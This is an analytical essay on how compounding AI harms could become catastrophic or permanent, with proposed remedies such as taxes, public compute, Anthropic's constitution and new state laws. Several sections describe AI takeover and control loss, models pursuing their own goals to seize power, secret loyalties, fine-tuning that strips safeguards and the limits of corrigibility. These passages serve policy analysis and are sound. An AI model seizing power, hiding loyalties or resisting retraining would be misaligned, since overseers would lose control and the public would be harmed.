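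Several of the harms have already begun on a small scale, so the second premise needs more argument than the first. Some harms could feed each other in pairs. Hackers might steal the knowledge needed to make AI-designed weapons, for instance, and people whom inequality has embittered might be easier to deceive. But Bales relies mainly on a more general mechanism, in which some harms weaken a society's capacity to deal with all the others. He describes four ways this could happen:

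- Unemployment and inequality could undermine the social contract. More people would try to join the elite, and those who failed might try to overthrow it with the support of everyone else who had lost out. The unrest would weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust a society. At its peak, Covid left British hospitals with little capacity for anything else.
- The rich might not act, because private hospitals and gated communities would protect them from much of the damage.
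- Disinformation and very rapid change could leave people unable to agree on what was wrong.

These arguments are not equally convincing. Covid exhausted hospitals, but it also led governments to finance vaccines at record speed, so a crisis can build capacity too. The rich are also less insulated than the argument assumes, since even gated communities depend on electricity. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. President Trump responded by denouncing a conspiracy against AI. The American elite was therefore aware of the danger but divided over it.

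Bales describes three ways that interacting harms could lead to catastrophe. In extreme power concentration, a few people, companies or countries get most of the benefits of AI, use surveillance and autonomous weapons to stay in control, and face a public too divided to stop them. In systemic control loss, AI ends up making most of the important decisions, as in gradual disempowerment. The third is AI takeover, which is easier when people are too disorganised to respond.

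Bales argues that AI could lead to both unrest and dictatorship, although the two seem to conflict because unrest weakens governments and a dictatorship needs a strong one. Bales suggests that AI could weaken some states and strengthen others, or that disorder could come first and create an opportunity for a coup.

Bales deliberately leaves out the benefits of AI, which might protect computers better than it attacks them or make governments more capable. One harm can also reduce another, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation that prevents other damage. He expects these effects to matter less in the worst scenarios, which are the ones he wants to understand.

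### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives more weight to a final trigger. Small disruptions wear down a society's resilience until some further event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The disruptions build up like greenhouse gas emissions, none of which matters much on its own. Bales's argument does not depend on a trigger, because a permanent oligarchy could form without a collapse.

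Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040, in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible. Governments of all kinds watch their citizens constantly, and ordinary household devices give criminals a way into people's homes and the networks that serve them.

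An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation make them unwilling to cooperate with the authorities or one another. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Without the existing instability and distrust, the world might have got through the same blackout with a few terrible weeks.

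The story shows how the pieces could fit together. It is not a forecast, and Kasirzadeh does not estimate how likely any step is.

### How much each round passes on

In Bales's example, disinformation disrupts a society, which increases unemployment. Unemployment alienates people, which makes them more susceptible to disinformation. As with Carvalho's loops of lost skill, the outcome depends on how much of the harm each round passes on. Suppose we can measure all these harms on one scale, and each round passes on a fraction *r* of the harm from the round before. A first shock of size 1 then produces further harm of *r*, *r*², *r*³ and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total, including the first shock, is 1/(1 − *r*).

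| Fraction passed on (*r*) | Total harm from a first shock of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1 | No limit |

The growth would eventually stop even at *r* = 1, if only because there is a limited number of jobs to lose. But the table shows why people who agree about the separate harms can disagree so much about the total. Raising *r* from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the damage, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 makes little difference. Nobody has measured *r* for any of these loops.

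The fraction for a whole loop is the product of the fractions for its links, so one weak link keeps it small. If two of the links in Bales's example passed on 0.9 and the other only 0.2, *r* would be about 0.16 and the total about 1.2. The link from disinformation to unemployment may well be that weak. But a society contains many loops, and their effects can add up.

People can also weaken a loop by striking, suing, voting or passing laws. If their resistance reduced *r* from 0.9 to 0.4, the total would fall from 10 to about 1.7. Engineers would call this resistance negative feedback, meaning a response that works against the original disturbance.

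Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, counts only the feedback that makes things worse. The societies they describe slide towards catastrophe with little opposition, but real societies have repeatedly fought over new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI, and won limits on its use. Jedlička adds that the people AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than the machine-breakers did.

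Society could respond to AGI even before it exists. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society that happens because people expect AGI, and that then redirects or prevents its development.

The criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries and mentions a threshold beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Her scenario also includes protests, but they only make matters worse, because governments respond to resistance against surveillance with more surveillance, and riots make it harder to restore order. In the example, such protests would raise *r* instead of lowering it.

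Resistance sometimes fails and sometimes wins concessions. Parliament responded to the English machine-breakers by making it a capital offence to destroy stocking frames, and the machines stayed, whereas the screenwriters got a contract. Much depends on whether those in power can safely ignore or crush the people who object.

### American voters and AI in November 2026

The US midterm elections are a useful early test because some Americans voted directly on AI before AGI had arrived. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that there were 41 local ballot measures about data centres in ten states, more than half of them in Ohio. Opponents of development won all but one. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes.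 Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

Money did not prevent this. Leading the Future, a campaign group that began with more than $100 million from technology investors, reported no new donations in the quarter before the election, while groups favouring stricter safety rules gained ground (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all campaigned on hard-line policies towards data centres, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026).

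But very few people chose a candidate because of AI. A Republican pollster whom Mills quotes found that it drove 1% of votes, the lowest of any issue he listed. In a New York Times/Siena poll, less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue (cited in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). AI may have had more influence indirectly. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) think it touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy, corruption and a feeling that the government serves the wealthy.

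Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose their seats had records that the magazine rated as favourable to AI. This proves little unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. The party as a whole was much friendlier to data centres than the Democrats were, and it was a terrible year for Republicans.

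The results support Jedlička's main point. People resisted instead of waiting passively, and their resistance may have real effects. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data-centre capacity, as Hashim (2026) notes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. Scarcer computing power would slow almost every use of AI.

This resistance might not break the loops that Bales and Kasirzadeh describe. Many voters objected to higher electricity bills and water use. A town in Ohio can keep a data centre out, but its accountants can still lose their jobs to a model running in another state. The winning candidates also disagree about what to do next.

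The total also depends on when resistance begins. Suppose *r* stays at 0.9 for the first five rounds before resistance cuts it to 0.4. The total is then about 5.1, half what it would have been without resistance but three times what it would have been if people had acted immediately. By 20 November California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories, but *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people in AI safety had already given up on policy as too slow.

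### Whether AGI would weaken resistance

The voters of 2026 still had jobs, and the police and army were still made up of people. If AGI took away the power to strike and gave rulers more obedient security forces, resistance might fade as the harms grew. In the example, *r* would start at 0.4 and slowly rise back towards 0.9.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a less violent way for this to happen. AGI systems that compete for attention make sudden, emotional problems seem more urgent than slow ones. Governments move money and staff to each new emergency, and the experts who might have prevented the next one leave. Eventually so few people can understand or challenge the AI's decisions that rebuilding this ability costs more than any government will pay. Elections continue, but the systems keep pursuing the values people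 gave them decades earlier.

In Sahoo's simulation, people pass this point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions only delay it to between 25 and 35 years. These figures come from the simulation's assumptions. Jedlička's criticism also applies to the simulation, since its main loops all reinforce one another.

The midterms do fit one part of Sahoo's account. Voters concentrated on large, ugly buildings they could see, which some in focus groups called "soulless". A gradual loss of expertise in a government department gives people nothing so visible to vote against. But visible targets can also help a movement grow, and one that starts with electricity bills may take up other issues.

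Resistance could also weaken because many people come to like or need AI. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" made up of AI companies and everyone whose living depends on them, and thinks attachment to AI companions could win the bloc more support. He also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was meant to remove, sometimes for decades. Past societies have usually corrected themselves in time, although we know less about those that didn't, and none faced machines more intelligent than people.

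### What "worldwide" adds

Many problems occur all over the world without threatening humanity's future. A worldwide harm is more dangerous than a collection of national ones if every country uses the same few systems, if no unaffected society remains for others to learn from or flee to, or if the situation becomes very hard to reverse. AGI alone would not guarantee any of these conditions, and the rivalry between the United States and China affects each of them differently.

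The whole world is unlikely to use the same AI systems, because the United States and China are rivals and neither government wants to depend on the other's AI. Even in Kasirzadeh's scenario, the world splits into an American-led and a Chinese-centred bloc with separate technology and finance, and smaller countries have to join one or the other. A fault in one bloc's systems might then not affect the other. But two blocs are still far less varied than 200 countries, and models from different companies already tend to make the same mistakes. The blocs could also damage each other in new ways. In the scenario, they wage economic war with automated sanctions and digital blockades.

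Jedlička doubts Kulveit and colleagues' fear that disempowerment would be both global and permanent. Even if AI affects every country, he expects countries to differ a great deal. The European Union's stronger worker protection and social security might absorb job losses better, the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. If unemployment ruined one region but not another, countries could learn from one another what had worked.

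Staying out altogether would be much harder. Japan severely limited foreign contact for over two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open its ports. A country that banned AGI would have no protection against other countries' AI-assisted hackers, and its exporters would have to compete with automated factories abroad.

Leaving might be difficult too. About three million people fled East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Rivalry between the blocs gave them somewhere to go, and West Germany's booming economy had plenty of work for them. A country whose machines did most of the work would have less reason to welcome immigrants.

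Lock-in can be technical or political. A railway's track gauge is an example of technical lock-in, because every locomotive and station has to match it. Changing the gauge is expensive but possible. In 1886, railways in the American South changed the gauge of more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days, after their owners had agreed on it. Political lock-in is harder to undo, because the people who would have to agree to the change benefit from the existing arrangement.

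Rivalry between countries works against political lock-in in some ways, since a badly run dictatorship may fall behind its competitors, lose a war, or have to explain to its people why their neighbours live better. But rivalry can also lock in the race to build AGI, because a country that slows down alone may fear defeat. A government can oppose almost any restriction by arguing that it would help a rival. Hashim and colleagues report that President Trump, attacking the opponents of AI and data centres, said "the only one that is happy about it is China".

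AGI alone would not be enough to create a single worldwide regime. One could emerge if a country got so far ahead that it could ignore or conquer the others, which is easier to imagine while China has much less computing power than the United States. It could also emerge if the rulers of both countries decided that they had more to fear from their own people than from each other.

### From severe harm to permanent harm

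Existential claims are about permanence, which takes more than severe damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki from October 2026, distinguishes three permanent outcomes:

- Extinction, in which no humans remain.
- Irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild enough of civilisation to have a viable future.
- Permanent disempowerment, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but have lost both their influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to regain it.

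The Sienickis argue that claiming a society will never recover requires separate evidence. If a society has not recovered after 50 years, that shows only that recovery takes longer than that. Anyone who claims the loss is permanent has to explain why recovery would remain impossible. Two disasters could kill the same number of people, but one might leave the survivors with books, engineers and working institutions while the other destroyed all three.

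Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid as a local crisis that became global within months. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it gives little reason to expect the collapse to last, since most economies recovered from Covid within a few years. Interconnection would make a collapse permanent only if it left nobody able to help others rebuild.

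The Sienickis also separate permanent outcomes that follow a catastrophe from those that arrive without one. In their notation, the total probability of a permanent outcome is *p*(1 − *Q*) plus the probability of one with no catastrophe, where *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *Q* is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome if one happens. If, for illustration, *p* is 10% and *Q* is 95%, catastrophes contribute 0.5%. If there is also a 1% chance that people gradually and permanently lose their influence without a catastrophe, the total is 1.5%. Two-thirds of that total comes from this gradual loss, which emergency stores and spare power stations would do nothing to prevent.

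Taken separately, most of the harms in the four claims look reversible. A later government can tax the rich or choose a better target than GDP. People can relearn a skill if enough books and teachers survive, as the US Naval Academy did with celestial navigation. But each repair needs somebody with the authority and a reason to order it, so concentrated power is the harm most likely to make the others permanent.

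Dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, lost a war or lost the army's loyalty. Machines could remove the need for loyal soldiers, and might go on enforcing a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death. But heirs would still quarrel, and foreign rivals might still win a war. Bales and Kasirzadeh give reasons to think that such a regime or collapse could last a long time, but neither shows that it would be permanent.

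## Proposed remedies and the conflicts between them

Most proposed remedies address only one premise of the argument. Revenue from a tax on AI could replace lost wages but leave the AI companies as powerful as before, while a public data centre could weaken a monopoly without saving jobs. Some remedies also conflict, because the simplest way to keep dangerous AI from being misused is to let very few people or organisations control it, which would concentrate power.

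### Creating more suppliers

Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool against control by a few companies. Since the 1970s, regulators have increasingly judged mergers by their effect on consumers, such as changes in price. He wants them to return to the broader aim of America's Sherman Act of 1890, which was to stop private companies from gaining political as well as economic power. They would then have to look at chains of ownership as well as market shares. Someone who owns 51% of company A, which owns 51% of B, which owns 51% of C, controls C with a claim on only about 13% of its profits.

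Blocking mergers does little to limit a company that grows by building better models. Carvalho also expects the AI companies to resist with lobbying and lawyers, and thinks citizens may have to rely on rivalry within the elite.

Public compute means data centres that governments pay for and open to researchers and smaller companies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain has committed £2 billion to expand its public compute twentyfold by 2030. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, whereas a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, compared with some 550,000 in the Colossus 2 cluster. This is enough capacity to test other people's models and train specialised ones, but not to compete with the leading developers. The chips are also mostly American. About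 70% of the national AI projects that one index tracks have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

### Guaranteeing access

Woodward and Rogoyski want countries that cannot build frontier models to negotiate guarantees of access to them, like those for energy supplies, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Such guarantees might have spared allied hospitals and banks the sudden suspension of access in June 2026.

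A government in a crisis may break its promises, so they also recommend national inference capacity, or data centres at home that can run an already trained model. This would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for trying to keep up with the most advanced developers. Important organisations would use two suppliers, preferably from different countries, keep an open-weight model as a third option, and regularly practise switching to it. Losing a supplier would then make their work worse but not stop it.

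Open-weight models have their own weaknesses as a fallback. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips. In July 2026, the United States was also reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to store the models themselves instead of relying on a website that hosts them.

Guaranteed access to AI addresses dependence on a supplier but does not prevent the loss of human skill. It could even make that loss worse, because a hospital that is certain its AI will always be available has less reason to keep its doctors practised at working without it.

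### Taxing AI and sharing ownership

Governments get much of their revenue from taxes on work, so they would lose money as AI replaced workers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a surcharge on the text that a model processes and produces for a customer. At a rate of 10%, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents.

The customer's country would collect the tax, wherever the data centre was. Argentina could therefore tax Argentines' use of an American model, which it can hardly do with a tax on profits. To stop companies under-reporting, cloud providers would check token counts against their own records. If that failed, the company would pay a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues admit that only the last method would work today. Some cloud providers also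 own AI developers or invest in them, which makes them unreliable monitors.

Proponents of a token tax prefer it to a tax on computing power because if engineers halve the computation needed to write a piece of code, a tax on computation also halves, although the code replaces as much human work as before. But the proposed token tax is a percentage of the price, so it would also halve if competition forced the AI company to pass on its savings.

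They would also exempt sales from one business to another, partly to avoid discouraging investment. This conflicts with another of their aims, removing the tax advantage that machines have over people. A firm that replaces its accountants with AI is a business customer, so the tax would not discourage the replacement.

A token tax would raise little at first. If people spent $200 billion a year on AI and all of it was taxable, a 10% tax would raise $20 billion, while the US federal government collects over $5 trillion a year. Irwin and colleagues suggest phasing the tax in as AI profits become very large. They expect the US government to oppose it, since it threatened tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. They think a group of countries acting together would be harder to pressure.

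In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed sharing the ownership of capital by having large companies hand over 2.5% of their value in shares every year to a fund for all adult citizens. If nobody sold, citizens would own about 22% of each company after ten years. In the earlier example of a country whose labour share halves, if everyone held an equal part of 22% of *all* capital, the poorer half would receive about 13% of capital income, slightly more than the 12% they needed to keep their share of total income.

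The government could hold the shares on everyone's behalf to stop people who were short of money from selling them. But if it also voted the shares, it would gain a large say in how the AI companies behaved, so a scheme that spread income widely could concentrate power.

### Building AI that refuses, and checking that it does

80,000 Hours suggests training AI systems to follow the law and testing the documents that guide their training, to make sure the systems would not help anyone seize power.

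Anthropic has adopted a version of this idea. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude, it asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help with them, even if Anthropic makes the request. Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether others can still check or undo that power, and whether they are acting openly.

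Claude's constitution addresses only part of the argument about power. It accepts that people seek advantage in ordinary business and politics, so Claude may help a company replace its staff or outcompete its rivals, even if thousands of such decisions together leave most people without influence. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models but not to some it trains for specialised purposes, and Anthropic can rewrite it.

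Outsiders need some way to check what developers have built. Auditors could search models for secret loyalties, and 80,000 Hours proposes giving bodies such as Congress access to the best models when it is unsafe to release them widely. It also warns that giving officials control over AI companies would make it harder for executives to seize power but might make it easier for the officials. Having several auditors who answer to different institutions would reduce this risk, though it would also make oversight slower and secrets harder to keep.

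Carvalho would go further and choose some members of the legislature by lot, as ancient Athens did for its councils. Citizens picked at random would owe nothing to campaign donors. They would also know less about government, which Carvalho thinks will matter less once AI can supply expertise. But if they relied on AI for advice, its developers might gain the influence donors had lost.

### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

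*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) is about a conflict within AI safety. It defines AGI as AI that is much better than people at every kind of intellectual work. If such a system pursued goals of its own, it might take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. But if it reliably did what its owners wanted, they could use it to take power themselves.

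A little algebra shows when the cure is worse than the disease. Let *a* be the chance that an AGI obeys its owners, *t* the chance that a disobedient AGI takes over, and *m* the chance that the owners of an obedient one use it to seize power. The total risk is (1 − *a*)*t* + *am*. With made-up values of 50% for *t* and 10% for *m*, raising *a* from 70% to 95% has these effects:

| | *a* = 70% | *a* = 95% |
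|---|---|---|
| Risk of AI takeover | 15% | 2.5% |
| Risk that owners seize power | 7% | 9.5% |
| Total | 22% | 12% |

The owners become more dangerous, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear, but the total risk still falls. It would rise only if an owner with an obedient AGI were more likely to cause a catastrophe than an AGI that obeyed nobody (*m* larger than *t*). Many people would dispute the calculation's assumption that both catastrophes are equally bad.

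In principle, developers could avoid the conflict by aligning AGI with everyone's interests instead of its owners'. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this but doubt that it would last, because whoever controls the model can use the same training methods to give it different goals. A small amount of extra training is enough to remove current models' safeguards. Training a model to be helpful and honest also makes it more useful to people with bad intentions, and users keep finding ways around its refusals.

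An AGI that strongly resisted misuse might defeat attempts to use it to seize power. But safety researchers also want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. A corrigible system would let its developers fix a dangerous mistake, and it would also let a dictator retrain it to serve him. Anthropic's constitution tries to get the benefits of both by allowing Claude to refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, while holding that it should not deceive or sabotage the people responsible for it, or resist being retrained. Claude's refusal to help with a coup is therefore only as secure as Anthropic's control over who can retrain it.

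Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that governance is more promising than technical alignment alone, since many policies reduce both dangers. Slowing the race between developers would give everyone more time to test systems. Outside risk assessments before release, clearer liability for damage and checks on customers' identities would probably help too. In the example, these policies would reduce *m* and *t* directly, whatever happened to *a*.

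### Many hands or few

Releasing a model's weights takes power away from its developer, but also gives the model to people who want to do harm. Suppose one user in ten million would use it to attempt a mass killing. If a company lets only 1,000 carefully chosen people use the model, there is almost certainly no such person among them. If a billion people use it, there are about 100, and even if the authorities stop 99% of them, about one will succeed. But the 1,000 might use their exclusive access to gain power over everyone else.

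Which danger is greater depends on the model. Today's open models help many small companies and let independent researchers study safety. A model that can only translate or write code for websites adds little to either danger. The conflict is sharpest for models that could help design a pathogen. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing abilities widely when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted institutions. That is sensible, but it gives considerable power to whoever decides which abilities are safe and which institutions are trustworthy.

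Open models also make AI harder to tax. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers buys no tokens, and Irwin and colleagues think governments might need to register and monitor advanced chips to find such companies. Governments that track every powerful computer to collect a tax could use the same records for other purposes.

At the opposite extreme is a single international project. In *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. According to 80,000 Hours, one possible benefit of a sole developer is that no competitors would press it to neglect safety. Another is that fewer people could misuse the AI's most dangerous abilities.

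But whoever controlled the project would control the only AGI. Member governments could share that control, but giving each a veto would let any one of them stop the project from fixing an urgent problem, and majority rule would let the majority use AGI against the minority. 80,000 Hours also points out that the struggle to control the project could be more dangerous than the competition the project replaced.

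In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, and the Soviet Union, which had no bombs yet, refused. Under a similar plan for AI, the leading country would also have to decide when to give up its lead, and the others would have the same reason for suspicion as the Soviet Union did.

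### Not building AGI

All four claims assume that AGI will be built, so one remedy is not to build it. Aguirre favours this, at least for the kind of AGI that companies are now pursuing. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

A ban on AGI would give up whatever AGI might do to advance medicine and reduce poverty, and today's AI would still flatter its users and perhaps reduce the hiring of young programmers. To enforce a ban, governments could limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, and inspect data centres for compliance. But according to Woodward and Rogoyski, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. Unless the ban also slowed the research, a limit just low enough to prevent AGI would have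 to fall by a factor of 64 over four years to keep preventing it, and might eventually cover computers that millions of people own.

The inspectors would have considerable power too. But a body that can only stop people from training models is less dangerous than one that owns an AGI, and its members would still need everyone else to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

### What exists in December 2026

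Governments and companies have so far concentrated on preventing accidents and attacks.

| Measure | Main duties | Status | Does it affect who holds power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 | Slightly, through plans for public compute |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours | In force from January 2027 | No |
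| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | In force from January 2027 | Only indirectly |
| White House accord | Internal safety teams, outside auditors, technical controls, board reviews | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | No |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the largest models, report incidents, avoid banned uses | Partly in force | In part, by banning some surveillance and manipulation |
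| Anthropic's constitution | Claude should refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power | In use since January 2026 | Yes, but only for one company's general models |

The state laws apply to the largest developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these companies.

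AI safety laws like California's leave out gradual harms. California's definition of a catastrophic risk covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. A million people losing their jobs over five years would not count, nor would a government that slowly stopped needing its citizens. The law also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but the cluster depends on funding from the legislature.

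President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to the White House accord on 29 September. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

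The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have now promised to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Stan adds that the director of national intelligence chairs the task force that agreed these dates with the companies. The accord may make AI safer while strengthening the ties between AI companies and the security state that worry Carvalho.

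The EU AI Act bans AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause them significant harm. It also bans scoring citizens by their social behaviour when this leads to unjustified treatment, and collecting images of faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases. These bans would make some kinds of political control harder, but the act exempts military and national security uses, where the danger of a coup is greatest. For the largest models, the accompanying code of practice singles out the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but not the concentration of power.

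Safety rules can still help indirectly. An auditor who examines a model for hidden dangers might find a secret loyalty, and a whistleblower might report one. But none of these measures taxes AI to replace lost wages, spreads ownership of it or guarantees foreign customers access to it.

### Who would carry out the remedies

Nearly all these remedies depend on legislatures, courts and regulators, which proponents of the argument expect AGI to weaken. Carvalho doubts that governments would pay everyone a basic income after AGI, because the people in charge would have no need to. 80,000 Hours warns that powerful people could remove safeguards when they became inconvenient. If the argument is right, a remedy that relies on the future goodwill of powerful people may fail when it is needed.

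Supporters reply that this is a reason to act early. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass taxes on AI while they still depend on their citizens. Carvalho adds that people agree on fair rules more easily before they know who will win, and before the winners have organised to defend what they have. But legislators who act early have to guess which dangers are real, and a bad rule can be as hard to remove as a good one. The gradual tax that Irwin and colleagues propose partly avoids this problem, since it would cost little if AI profits never became very large.

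The objection also applies more strongly to a basic income, which a government can cancel with one vote, than to the release of model weights, which a government cannot recall once thousands of organisations in other countries have stored them.

The legal form of a remedy can affect how secure it is, as Alaska's oil fund shows. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of certain oil revenues into a permanent fund, a year before oil began to flow through the pipeline from the state's largest field. The state cannot spend the fund's principal without another amendment, but only an ordinary law provides for the yearly dividend to residents, which began in 1982. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year.
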